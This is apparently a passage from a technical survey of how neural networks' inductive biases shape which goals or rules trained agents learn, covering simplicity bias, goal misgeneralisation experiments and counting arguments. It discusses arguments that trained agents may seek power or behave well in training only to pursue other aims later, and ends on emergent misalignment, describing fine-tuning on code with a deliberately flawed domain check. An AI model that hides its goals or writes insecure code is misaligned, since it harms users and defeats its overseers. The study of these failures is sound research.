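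A single-cue policy results whenever one positive weight exceeds the combined absolute values of the other two numbers. The odd policies occur only when none of the three numbers exceeds the other two combined in absolute value, which happens in fewer draws. The network therefore produces single-cue policies more often, even though nobody built in a preference for them. It produces coin followers and exit followers equally often, but doubling the size of the coin's feature raises the coin follower's share to 63% and lowers the exit follower's to 17%.

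Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this on a larger scale, using a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies fitted a curve that, extrapolated to all possible functions, implies that the most common function is about 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the rarest.

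The common functions were all simple. To measure simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out a function's 128 outputs as a string and computed its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when the string contains repetitions that a compression program could exploit. A result from algorithmic information theory led them to expect a bound of the form

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f) + b}$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, $K(f)$ is its complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network. Simplicity raises the ceiling on a function's probability exponentially. They then argued that training inherits this bias, on the informal assumption that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on small random batches of examples) samples the fitting weights nearly uniformly.

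A bias towards simple functions might still be too weak to matter, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Roughly $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) found that the two effects nearly cancel in ordinary networks. Each extra bit of complexity halves a given function's probability and doubles the number of functions, so the total probability at each level of complexity is about the same. If a given function's probability fell only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total would grow as $2^{0.2K}$, and functions 100 bits more complex would together be about a million times as likely.

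Mingard and colleagues tested how a network's preference for simple functions affects generalisation by weakening that preference. They used networks with tanh units (units that squash their output into the range −1 to 1), in which drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution reduces the bias towards simplicity. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse, although even they gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Widening the distribution of initial weights also hurt networks trained on standard image datasets.

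### Is it the network or the optimiser?

According to the volume hypothesis, simple functions take up most of the space of weights that fit the training data, so gradient descent might be just a fast way to find a typical point in that space. One can test this by replacing gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws weights at random until a draw classifies every training example correctly.

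In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested guess and check, which draws random weights until the network fits the training set. They drew each weight of LeNet, a small image classifier, from between −1 and 1, and used tasks with two classes of image. Guess and check takes exponentially longer as the training set grows, so it works only with a handful of examples. In that setting, the random networks that fit the training set classified new images about as well as those trained with SGD.

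Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and the same range of starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and guess and check 82.8%. Starting weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny as soon as SGD fits the examples, and SGD then barely changes the weights. The corridor agent that starts at $(0, 10)$ stalls in the same way. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a whole layer of such a network does not change its classifications.

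Peleg and Hein then varied the shape of the network. Making it wider helped SGD but left guess and check mostly unaffected, so they attribute that benefit to the optimiser. Making it deeper hurt both about equally, which suggests that the harm comes from the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proved a related result for matrix factorisation, a simpler model that fills in the missing entries of a table by multiplying matrices. Guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than chance. But more depth improves guess and check in that model, so the effect of depth seems to depend on the task or the model.

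A theorem from October 2026 supports the other side. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights someone draws uniformly from all those, within fixed limits, that fit $n$ examples. If a much smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could explain the data, the random network's chance of error on a new input is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

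$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

The proof shows that a small network can be embedded in the large one in a vast number of ways, with the leftover weights set to almost any values that don't interfere. For $w = 5$, $d = 3$, $W = 1000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 150,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The result still holds, though with a weaker bound, if an adversary corrupts some of the labels.

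These findings are compatible, because a network picked at random from those that fit the training data can do much better than chance and still do much worse than a well-trained one. Mingard and colleagues similarly attribute large networks' ability to generalise at all mainly to the simplicity bias, but allow that SGD has a role of its own in making one network generalise better than another.

But the dispute is mostly about new inputs of the same kind as the training data. In the corridor, the coin follower and the exit follower both handle such inputs without error. Neither side's evidence shows which of two equally simple rules a network will learn.

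### Paying for complexity with data

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how the balance between fit and simplicity changes as data accumulates. It analyses an idealised Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities after each observation. A region of weights can gain probability by containing a setting that fits the data well, or by containing many settings that fit almost as well as its best one.

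The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures the second quality. Around a setting with minimum loss, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$. With one weight and a loss of $w^2$, the condition is $|w| < \sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With a loss of $w^4$, $\lambda = 1/4$. If $\epsilon$ is one ten-thousandth, the weight can vary by up to 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A low $\lambda$ means the weights need less precision, and in this sense the solution is simpler. The regression example has two weights but $\lambda = 1/2$, because moving along the line of weights that fit the data does not change the loss.

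Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with regret, the best achievable expected return minus the policy's own. After $n$ episodes, the learner's probability for a region is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where

$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

and $G$ is the estimated regret of the best policy in the region. Regret counts in proportion to $n$, complexity only in proportion to $\log n$. A simple policy with some regret can therefore win at first and lose later. If policy 2 has less regret than policy 1 but a higher coefficient, it takes over at a number of episodes $n^*$ given by

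$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}{G_1 - G_2}$$

Suppose the coin and the exit are on different sides in 10% of episodes. An exit follower loses the whole reward in those episodes. A coin follower loses none, but its coefficient is higher by 100. The right-hand side is then 1,000, and the coin follower becomes the preferred policy after about 9,100 episodes. If the coin and the exit are on different sides in only 1% of episodes, this takes about 117,000 episodes. If they are never on different sides, the two policies have equal regret, and the advantage of the exit follower, which is simpler, keeps growing with more episodes.

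Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction in a grid of 11 by 11 cells, where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. In one setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere at all in the other 60%. About 25 networks, each with its own seed, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. A typical run went through three stages:

| Stage | What the mouse does | Average estimated $\lambda$ |
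|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 29.5 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on a shortest route | 125.5 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 328.3 |

Regret stayed nearly flat within each stage and dropped sharply between stages, as the coefficient jumped. The estimates varied between runs, with standard deviations of about 6, 46 and 85. Within the second and third stages, the coefficient drifted down while the behaviour hardly changed, which Elliott and colleagues interpret as SGD finding simpler representations of the same policy. Some runs skipped the second stage when rewards lost less value with delay and the cheese was more often away from the corner.

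If training had stopped at the second stage, the mouse would have gone to the corner and usually missed cheese elsewhere. On this account, a long plateau is weak evidence that the policy has finished changing.

The theory has gaps. The theorem assumes that an optimal policy almost always receives the best possible return, as it does when actions have predictable results. The link between the Bayesian learner and SGD is also unproved, so the experiment supports only an analogy between them. The formula leaves out the learner's initial probabilities, which matter less as data accumulates but can matter a lot early on. When two policies have the same regret and the same coefficient, as the coin and exit followers do when their features are the same size, the leading terms don't distinguish between them.

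### Simple relative to what?

What counts as simple for a network depends partly on the form of its inputs, much as simplicity depends on the choice of language in Goodman's "grue" example. In the random draw, replacing the exit's side with a signal for whether the two cues agree, coded as 1 or −1, gives the coin follower about 55% of the fitting weights and the exit follower none, because no weighted sum of these inputs can implement the exit rule. A network with a hidden layer could learn the rule, but it would need more weights.

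Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can describe any set of initial probabilities as a preference for simplicity by inventing a language that gives the most likely hypotheses the shortest names. They look for a less arbitrary choice in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computer program as a possible predictor. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$. The method averages the programs' predictions by weight and updates the weights as data arrives.

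To choose a programming language, they give the method access to everything the observer already has, such as software, datasets and the contents of the internet. They call this the observer's information vantage point. A rule is "accessible" if a short program can produce it from that starting point. A long text such as *Hamlet* is accessible to anyone connected to a library that holds it, because a short command can fetch it.

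The main theorem compares this method with any other predictor on any sequence of data, using log loss, which is higher the less probability a predictor gave to what happened. Up to a constant, the method's total loss exceeds the other predictor's by no more than the information that the other predictor's code contains about the data beyond what the observer had. Another predictor can therefore do much better only if some of the answers are built into it. A second theorem shows that no short program can create such information from nothing.

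This is a reason to prefer accessible rules, even though no-free-lunch theorems rule out a guarantee that they are true. But nobody can run the method, because it would have to determine what every program eventually outputs, and no algorithm can do that. The hidden constant can also be large enough to matter on a small problem. Finally, the bound limits only the total loss over a whole sequence, so the loss can all fall on one input. If a rival has 10 bits of relevant information, the method may lose all 10 bits on the input that matters most, by giving the correct outcome a probability of about one in a thousand.

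Whether real networks approximate Solomonoff induction is an open question. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the results on random weights as suggestive evidence that they do, since small networks can encode small logical circuits, and circuits with memory can run programs. They don't settle whether the bias extends to all short programs or how practical optimisers affect it.

### When the simple rule is the wrong one

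A preference for simple rules helps only if the intended rule is simple for the network. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that easy solutions to hard problems deserve suspicion. If a problem has occupied engineers for decades, a rule that a tiny network can learn probably depends on a superficial feature of the dataset. The paper suggests training a low-capacity network on the data as a check. If that network does well, the dataset probably contains a shortcut, which testing on held-out data from the same source would not reveal.

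In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Either half of the image was enough to determine the class, but the networks relied on the digit alone. When the researchers scrambled which digit went with which photograph, accuracy fell to chance, even though the photographs were still enough to determine the class.

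One mechanism behind such results is gradient starvation. With logistic loss, each example's gradient is scaled by one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct class. At the start that probability is about 0.5, so the scaling factor is also about 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised the probability to 0.99, the factor is 0.01, fifty times smaller. This slows the learning of every feature in that example, including the intended one, which might have needed many more steps to learn.

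A few training examples where the easy feature and the intended rule give different answers help, because the model gets them wrong and so their gradients stay large. Their total contribution may still be small. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct class's logit has a size of one minus the probability the model gives that class. If the easy feature works in 99.9% of examples and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 in those, the common examples contribute about 0.01 to the average gradient size over the whole training set, and the exceptions contribute about 0.001. A model with spare capacity may also memorise the exceptions one by one and never learn the intended rule.

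### Counting policies to predict training

Some people forecast what a trained AI system will be like directly from the set of policies that fit its training. They argue that because most goals that fit the training rewards have some property, the system will probably have it too. Some conclude that trained agents will seek power, or that they will behave well in training only so that they can pursue something else later. Some explicitly assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from those compatible with the rewards.

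In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise, because almost all functions that fit a training set are wrong about new data. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, which trained networks on 64 of 128 inputs, $2^{64}$ functions fit the training data, and picking one uniformly at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. Real networks do far better on simple targets, so training does not resemble a uniform draw from functions.

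Defenders of counting arguments replied that one should count settings of the weights, or programs weighted by their length, instead of functions. Simple functions then count for more, which avoids the absurd conclusion about generalisation. But a defender has to show that policies with the property occupy more of the weight space or have shorter descriptions, not just that there are many of them.

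The corridor shows how much the choice matters. These are the chances of ending at each fitting policy under five ways of picking one, rounded to the nearest percentage point:

| How one picks a fitting policy | Follows the coin | Follows the exit | Either odd policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from the four functions | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Random weights, features of equal size | 36% | 36% | 29% |
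| Random weights, coin's feature twice as large | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Gradient descent from zero, squared error, coin's feature twice as large | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, but starting at $(0, 1)$ | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Counting goals instead of policies runs into the same difficulty. In this example, an agent places value $w$ on the coin and $1 - w$ on the exit. If $w$ is uniform between 0 and 1, half of all goals lead the agent to follow the coin. If we describe the same goals by $v = \sqrt{w}$ and make $v$ uniform instead, only 29% do. Neither description is more neutral than the other.

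A more modest reply is to use counting only to choose among candidates that are about equally simple, when nobody knows of a reason for training to favour one. That seems reasonable for the coin and the exit when their features are the same size. It becomes weaker once someone knows of a difference in feature size, starting weights or pretraining. The maze agent of Langosco and colleagues, which favoured colour over shape, shows how lopsided the outcome can be even when the rewards fit both candidates equally well.

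A defender can also argue that the conclusion doesn't depend on which goal training selects. If agents with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources, for example, the forecast would be the same under many weightings of those goals. This argument still assumes that the trained system pursues some goal consistently enough to act on that benefit, which fitting the rewards does not imply. If the argument is that most goals lead to the same behaviour, the majority also has to be large enough that the training bias can't outweigh it. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' network, the probabilities of individual functions may differ by a factor of $10^{39}$, so the bias could outweigh even a majority of a billion to one in the number of functions.

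## Predicting which goal a small trained agent will pursue

When two goals coincide in training, researchers can find out which one an agent learned by testing it where the goals differ. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation this way in deep reinforcement learning, using modified Procgen games. Their agents saw only the pixels on the screen and trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Training usually ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels.

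In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. The other games are mazes. In keys and chests, the agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere the agent can reach | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
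| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top-right corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow diagonal line | Red diagonal line and yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The results were consistent across several random seeds. In the keys and chests task, half of the keys in the test levels were useless, and the detours to fetch them delayed the reward. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it does so more often than it opens chests, and in training collecting keys usually led to reward.

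### How many exceptions it takes

Langosco and colleagues also trained several CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the training levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. The training set had 100,000 levels, so 2% was still 2,000 levels, and the agent trained for 200 million steps.

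A similar change helped less in the maze, where the experimenters placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right and varied the region's size. Agents did better on fully randomised mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, possibly because heading for the corner still works well when the cheese is near it. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to learn to fetch coins anywhere. The number of exceptions and their distance from the usual place therefore don't seem to be enough to predict the result across games.

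The two groups also differ slightly on how completely the original agent ignores the coin. Both compared the agent's performance with the coin visible and invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often when it was visible, while Shah and colleagues found that theirs earned almost the same reward either way.

### Deciding whether an agent has a goal

An agent that earns little reward might be pursuing the wrong goal or no goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory $z$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. One treats the policy as an agent that tries to maximise some reward function $R$. The other treats it as a device $d$, a fixed rule that need not aim at anything. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by a prior probability $\eta$:

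$$p_{\text{agent}}(z) = \sum_R p(z \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(z) = \sum_d p(z \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and, on average over its test trajectories, $p_{\text{agent}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{device}}$.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a grid of 20 by 20 cells, using trajectories from simple rules rather than a trained network. When the rule was to walk straight to where the goal used to be, the negative log probabilities were 14.1 for the agent and 30 for the device, making the agent explanation about 8 million times as likely. When the rule was to wander at random until it met a familiar path, the figures were 72 and 69, which favours the device. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and the answer depends on the priors. For the Procgen agents, they instead proposed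 a plausible goal and, in CoinRun, tested it against an alternative.

The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just moving right. In levels with a wall it could walk through, the agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better.

PPO also trains a critic, a second output that estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same rewards. Anyone using the critic to predict the agent's path would have expected it to stop at the wall.

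### A correct reward with the wrong result

In all these games the reward was correct, and the experimenters introduced the unfamiliar inputs. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent's own actions produced the unfamiliar inputs. The agent earned reward by chopping trees in a small grid world that never reset. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best policy was to chop fewer when they were scarce.

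At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. While it was this unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, which was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". The agent then became good enough to remove every tree in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. In a variant where trees couldn't regrow once all of them were gone, it chopped them all down, and further learning couldn't bring them back.

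Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account of goal misgeneralisation shows only that an agent could learn either goal, not which one it will learn. Many of their examples were also built to show the failure, so they provide little evidence of how common it is. Predicting the goal requires a collection of agents with different training histories.

### Mazes with coloured shapes

Brown and Young (2026) built such a collection in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents trained in 8-by-8 mazes, each containing a goal object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching the object earned 1 point and ended the episode, and any step that didn't reach it lost 0.1 points. The network had 4.8 million parameters and was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters across the whole image.

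Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one object each for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents altogether. For a second analysis, they added agents that had trained with a distractor (an object that gives no reward) in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

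In the test, each maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They used 24 objects, including some with a new colour (green) and new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond). This gave 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Training had never rewarded the agents for choosing between two goal objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

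In fact they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, in the way that Elo ratings score chess players. The probability that the agent prefers object A to object B then depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

No set of scores could describe an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Across the larger set of agents, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

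### Three patterns in the choices

Brown and Young measured how strongly an agent favours a feature by averaging the scores of all the objects that have it. They call this average the agent's value for the feature, but it only summarises the agent's behaviour.

Shape usually influenced an agent's choice of object more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross went for other crosses much more than for other red objects. The strength of the effect depended on the particular feature, though. An agent trained on a red diamond favoured red objects strongly and diamonds only weakly. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

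Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to a known bias of convolutional networks. But Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks, and their maze agent followed colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Knowing that an agent uses a convolutional network is therefore not enough to predict whether it will prefer shape. One would also need to know how easily the network picks up the particular colours and shapes on the screen.

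Values also persisted from one stage of training to the next. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal had a much higher value than it did in agents whose first goal had a different feature instead. So an agent's most recent goal is not enough to predict its choices.

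The third pattern is that old values block new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross already goes for red things when the second stage starts, so it has less to learn. Its value for red rises further, but its value for crosses ends up much lower than in an agent trained on the red cross alone. In the learning curves, reward often drops when the goal changes, but in some runs it doesn't, because the new goal has a feature that the agent already pursues.

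Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in animals, which they also call blocking. An animal that has learned that one signal predicts food learns little about a second signal that later appears alongside the first. Brown and Young based their predictive model partly on a theory of this kind of learning.

### Latent policy gradients

The model, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten latent variables $w$, meaning numbers that no one observes directly. It simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

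$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $\phi$ is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks the object's colour and shape, and $S$ is a matrix that describes how salient the features are. All agents share the same $S$, while $w$ depends on the agent's training. With objects $a$ and $b$ in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

and the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

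During a training stage with one goal object, the probability of reaching it is $p = e^v/(e^v + 1)$. The simulation adjusts $w$ by gradient ascent to increase $p + \tau h(p)$. Here $h(p)$ is the entropy, which is largest when $p$ is one half, so this term stops the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The gradient works out as

$$(1 - \tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^T\phi$$

Every step therefore moves $w$ in the same direction, $S^T\phi$, and $w$ stops changing when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, which gives a final value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

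The values of $w$ that give the goal a value of exactly $1/\tau$ form a plane (strictly a hyperplane, since $w$ has ten dimensions). The direction $S^T\phi$ is at right angles to it, so a complete training stage projects $w$ onto the plane:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot Sw}{\|S^T\phi\|^2}\,S^T\phi$$

This is the nearest point at which the new goal has the required value, just as gradient descent in the corridor ended at the nearest weights that fitted the data. A second stage starts from this point and projects $w$ onto the plane for that stage's goal.

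The diagonal entries of the matrix $SS^T$ give how fast each feature gains value when it is part of the goal: 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. The off-diagonal entries describe how training on one feature affects another. For example, the entry for cross and ring is −1.5, so training on crosses makes rings less attractive.

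Brown and Young chose $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting value for $w$, 57 numbers in all, to match the agents' observed choices as closely as possible. These numbers are the same for all 298 agents. The model's only input specific to each agent is the sequence of objects that agent trained with.

### A two-stage example

The calculation is easy to do by hand if we ignore effects between features and start all values at zero. Suppose red and diamond have strength 4, cross has strength 8, and the goal's final value is 1.5. At each stage, we find how far the goal's value falls short of 1.5 and split that shortfall between its two features in proportion to their strengths.

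An agent first trains on a red diamond. The shortfall is 1.5, and red and diamond have equal strengths, so each gets 0.75. The agent then trains on a red cross, which already has a value of 0.75 because it is red, so the shortfall is now only 0.75. Red gets a third of that, which raises it to 1, and cross gets the other two thirds, which is 0.5. Diamond stays at 0.75 because the second stage doesn't include a diamond.

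| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In a maze with a red ring and a blue cross, where neither the ring shape nor the colour blue has any value, the agent trained only on the red cross should reach the blue cross first in 51% of episodes and the red ring first in 31%. The agent that trained on the red diamond first should reach the red ring first in 51% and the blue cross first in 31%. Both agents finished training on the same red cross and learned to reach it equally well, so this difference doesn't show up in their final training reward.

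The example also shows when the order of the stages matters. The cross ends with a value of 1 if it comes in the first goal and 0.5 if it comes in the second. But if the goals share no feature, such as a blue diamond and a red cross, neither stage affects the other's features, so the final values are the same in either order. This agrees with Brown and Young's finding that reversing the stages often changed the trained agents' values a lot when the goals shared a feature, and had no strong effect when they didn't.

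### How well the predictions do

Brown and Young compared their model with simplified or altered versions. They scored each one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Tested on held-out training sequences | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
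| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions clearly worse, but leaving out only the order makes very little difference when both kinds of agent are available for fitting. This may be partly because order matters mainly when the two goals share exactly one feature, which is true of only 40 of the 96 two-stage sequences without distractors. Order helps more in the last column, where the model is fitted without any two-stage agents and has to predict the effect of a second stage.

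No model that adds separate values for colour and shape could do better than 0.125 on the full set of agents. Latent policy gradients cover 89% of the distance from equal probabilities to that limit. They correctly predict which object the agent prefers in 88% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, this fell to 79%, compared with 72% for the version that uses only the last stage. Some of the model's success therefore comes from predicting whether an agent will reach either object.

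The evidence comes from one network architecture, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Brown and Young ran each training sequence with only one random seed. They argue that the many similar sequences partly make up for this, but they can't separate the effect of a particular sequence from chance variation in its single run. Someone also has to supply the list of features and fit the salience matrix to the choices of trained agents. The model can then predict the result of a new sequence made of known colours and shapes, but it can't predict how salient a new feature will be.

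### How the inside of an agent responds to its environment

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) examines the network itself, whereas Brown and Young inferred their latent variables from behaviour. It uses the mouse-and-cheese grid in which Elliott and colleagues had found three stages of training: moving up or left at random, heading for the top-left corner, and going to the cheese.

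A susceptibility measures how part of a network would respond to a small change in the environment. For a component $C$, such as one layer, let $\lambda_C$ be the local learning coefficient when only that component's weights can vary. Now make one starting position $s$ slightly more common, by moving a share $h$ of all episodes to it. To a good approximation, the susceptibility is

$$\chi_C(s) = \frac{\partial \lambda_C}{\partial h}$$

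The number is positive if more episodes from $s$ would make the component more complex, and negative if they would make it simpler. Elliott and colleagues estimate it for every starting position and each of six components by sampling many slightly altered versions of the network and measuring how their regret varies.

In the first stage, most of the starting positions from which the mouse can't reach the cheese had susceptibilities close to zero. In the exceptions, the mouse starts on the left edge with the cheese just to the right of the top-left corner, or on the top edge with the cheese just below that corner. The mouse always misses the cheese but ends up right next to it.

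Elliott and colleagues suspected that these near misses help the agent learn the final policy, so they removed them from training. Only about twenty of the 14,520 positions are near misses, and they make up less than one in a thousand training episodes. Without them, 67 of 100 runs reached the third stage, compared with 96 of 105 normal runs. Removing the mirror-image positions at the opposite corner had no significant effect (89 of 100 runs reached the third stage). So a measurement made early in training identified a few experiences that strongly affected which policy the agent later learned.

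Susceptibilities also differed between situations in which the agent behaved equally well. At the start of the third stage, the mouse went straight to the cheese from every direction, but the starting positions fell into two groups, with lower susceptibilities when the mouse was to the right of the cheese, below it or both. The second-stage policy could already solve the positions in this lower group, so the network may handle them with a simpler routine and the rest with a newer one. As training continued, the groups moved closer together and the spread of the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold on average, although the policy hardly changed.

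Similar differences appeared when the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere. In 79% of 101 runs, one or two directions stood out early in training, and these varied with the seed. Under uniform training, the direction with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese was the only one to stand out in around 15% of runs. When added episodes with the mouse in that position made up an extra 30% of training, it was the only one to stand out in 77 of 100 runs.

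To check that the differences affected how the network works, Elliott and colleagues pushed its internal activations, while it was choosing a move, towards those it would have if the cheese were on the opposite side of the mouse. They measured how hard they had to push before the network chose a wrong move. At the last hidden layer, the directions that stood out took more pushing in 76% of measurable runs.

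The traces of earlier stages were less clear than in Brown and Young's agents. With other settings, some runs skipped the second stage. At the end of training, the susceptibilities of these runs differed from those of the others. But when Elliott and colleagues compared all the runs 6,000 steps after each had entered the third stage, the difference was no longer significant. Most of the difference at the end of training apparently came from how long the agents had spent in the final stage.

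The contrast may be due to what the later training covers. An agent that trains on a red cross after a blue diamond no longer encounters anything blue, so its rewards never correct its old preference. The mouse still encounters cheese in all parts of the grid, so further training can keep simplifying how the network handles every position.

The measurements don't all agree. The difference in resistance to pushing persisted to the end of training, even as the two groups of susceptibilities merged. It was also larger in runs that had skipped the second stage, the opposite of what we would expect if that stage had left a separate routine behind. Estimating susceptibilities also takes a lot of computation, because it requires measuring the regret of every sampled version of the network. Elliott and colleagues informally tried using susceptibilities to design a set of starting positions that would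 reshape the third stage, but the results were not clear enough to pursue.

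## Predicting how fine-tuning a language model affects other inputs

Brown and Young could predict their maze agents' choices with ten latent variables because the agents had been trained on little besides one or two goals, and someone had listed every feature those goals could have. A language model has had much more training before fine-tuning begins, and it already has internal features for languages, historical periods, professions and kinds of people. Fine-tuning may use only a few thousand examples, which the model can fit by making one of these features more active. Its behaviour on other inputs then depends largely on what that feature did before fine-tuning.

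A common method of fine-tuning, called LoRA, shows how small the change can be. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. In the smallest version, of rank 1, the addition to a weight matrix $W$ is the product of two vectors $u$ and $v$. If $x$ is the activation, the list of numbers that represents the input at that point in the network, the output becomes

$$Wx + (v \cdot x)\,u$$

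The update pushes every input along the same direction $u$, by an amount $v \cdot x$ that depends on the input. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found that one such update, trained on harmful examples from a narrow field, can make a model give harmful answers on many other subjects. A single direction can hold little new knowledge about how to be harmful on every subject, so the model probably had most of that knowledge already.

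### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect by accident and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on coding tasks in which the assistant's code has a security flaw. In one example, the user needs a function that fetches alerts only from mycompany.com, but the assistant's check treats a dot as "any character", so it also accepts notmycompany.com.

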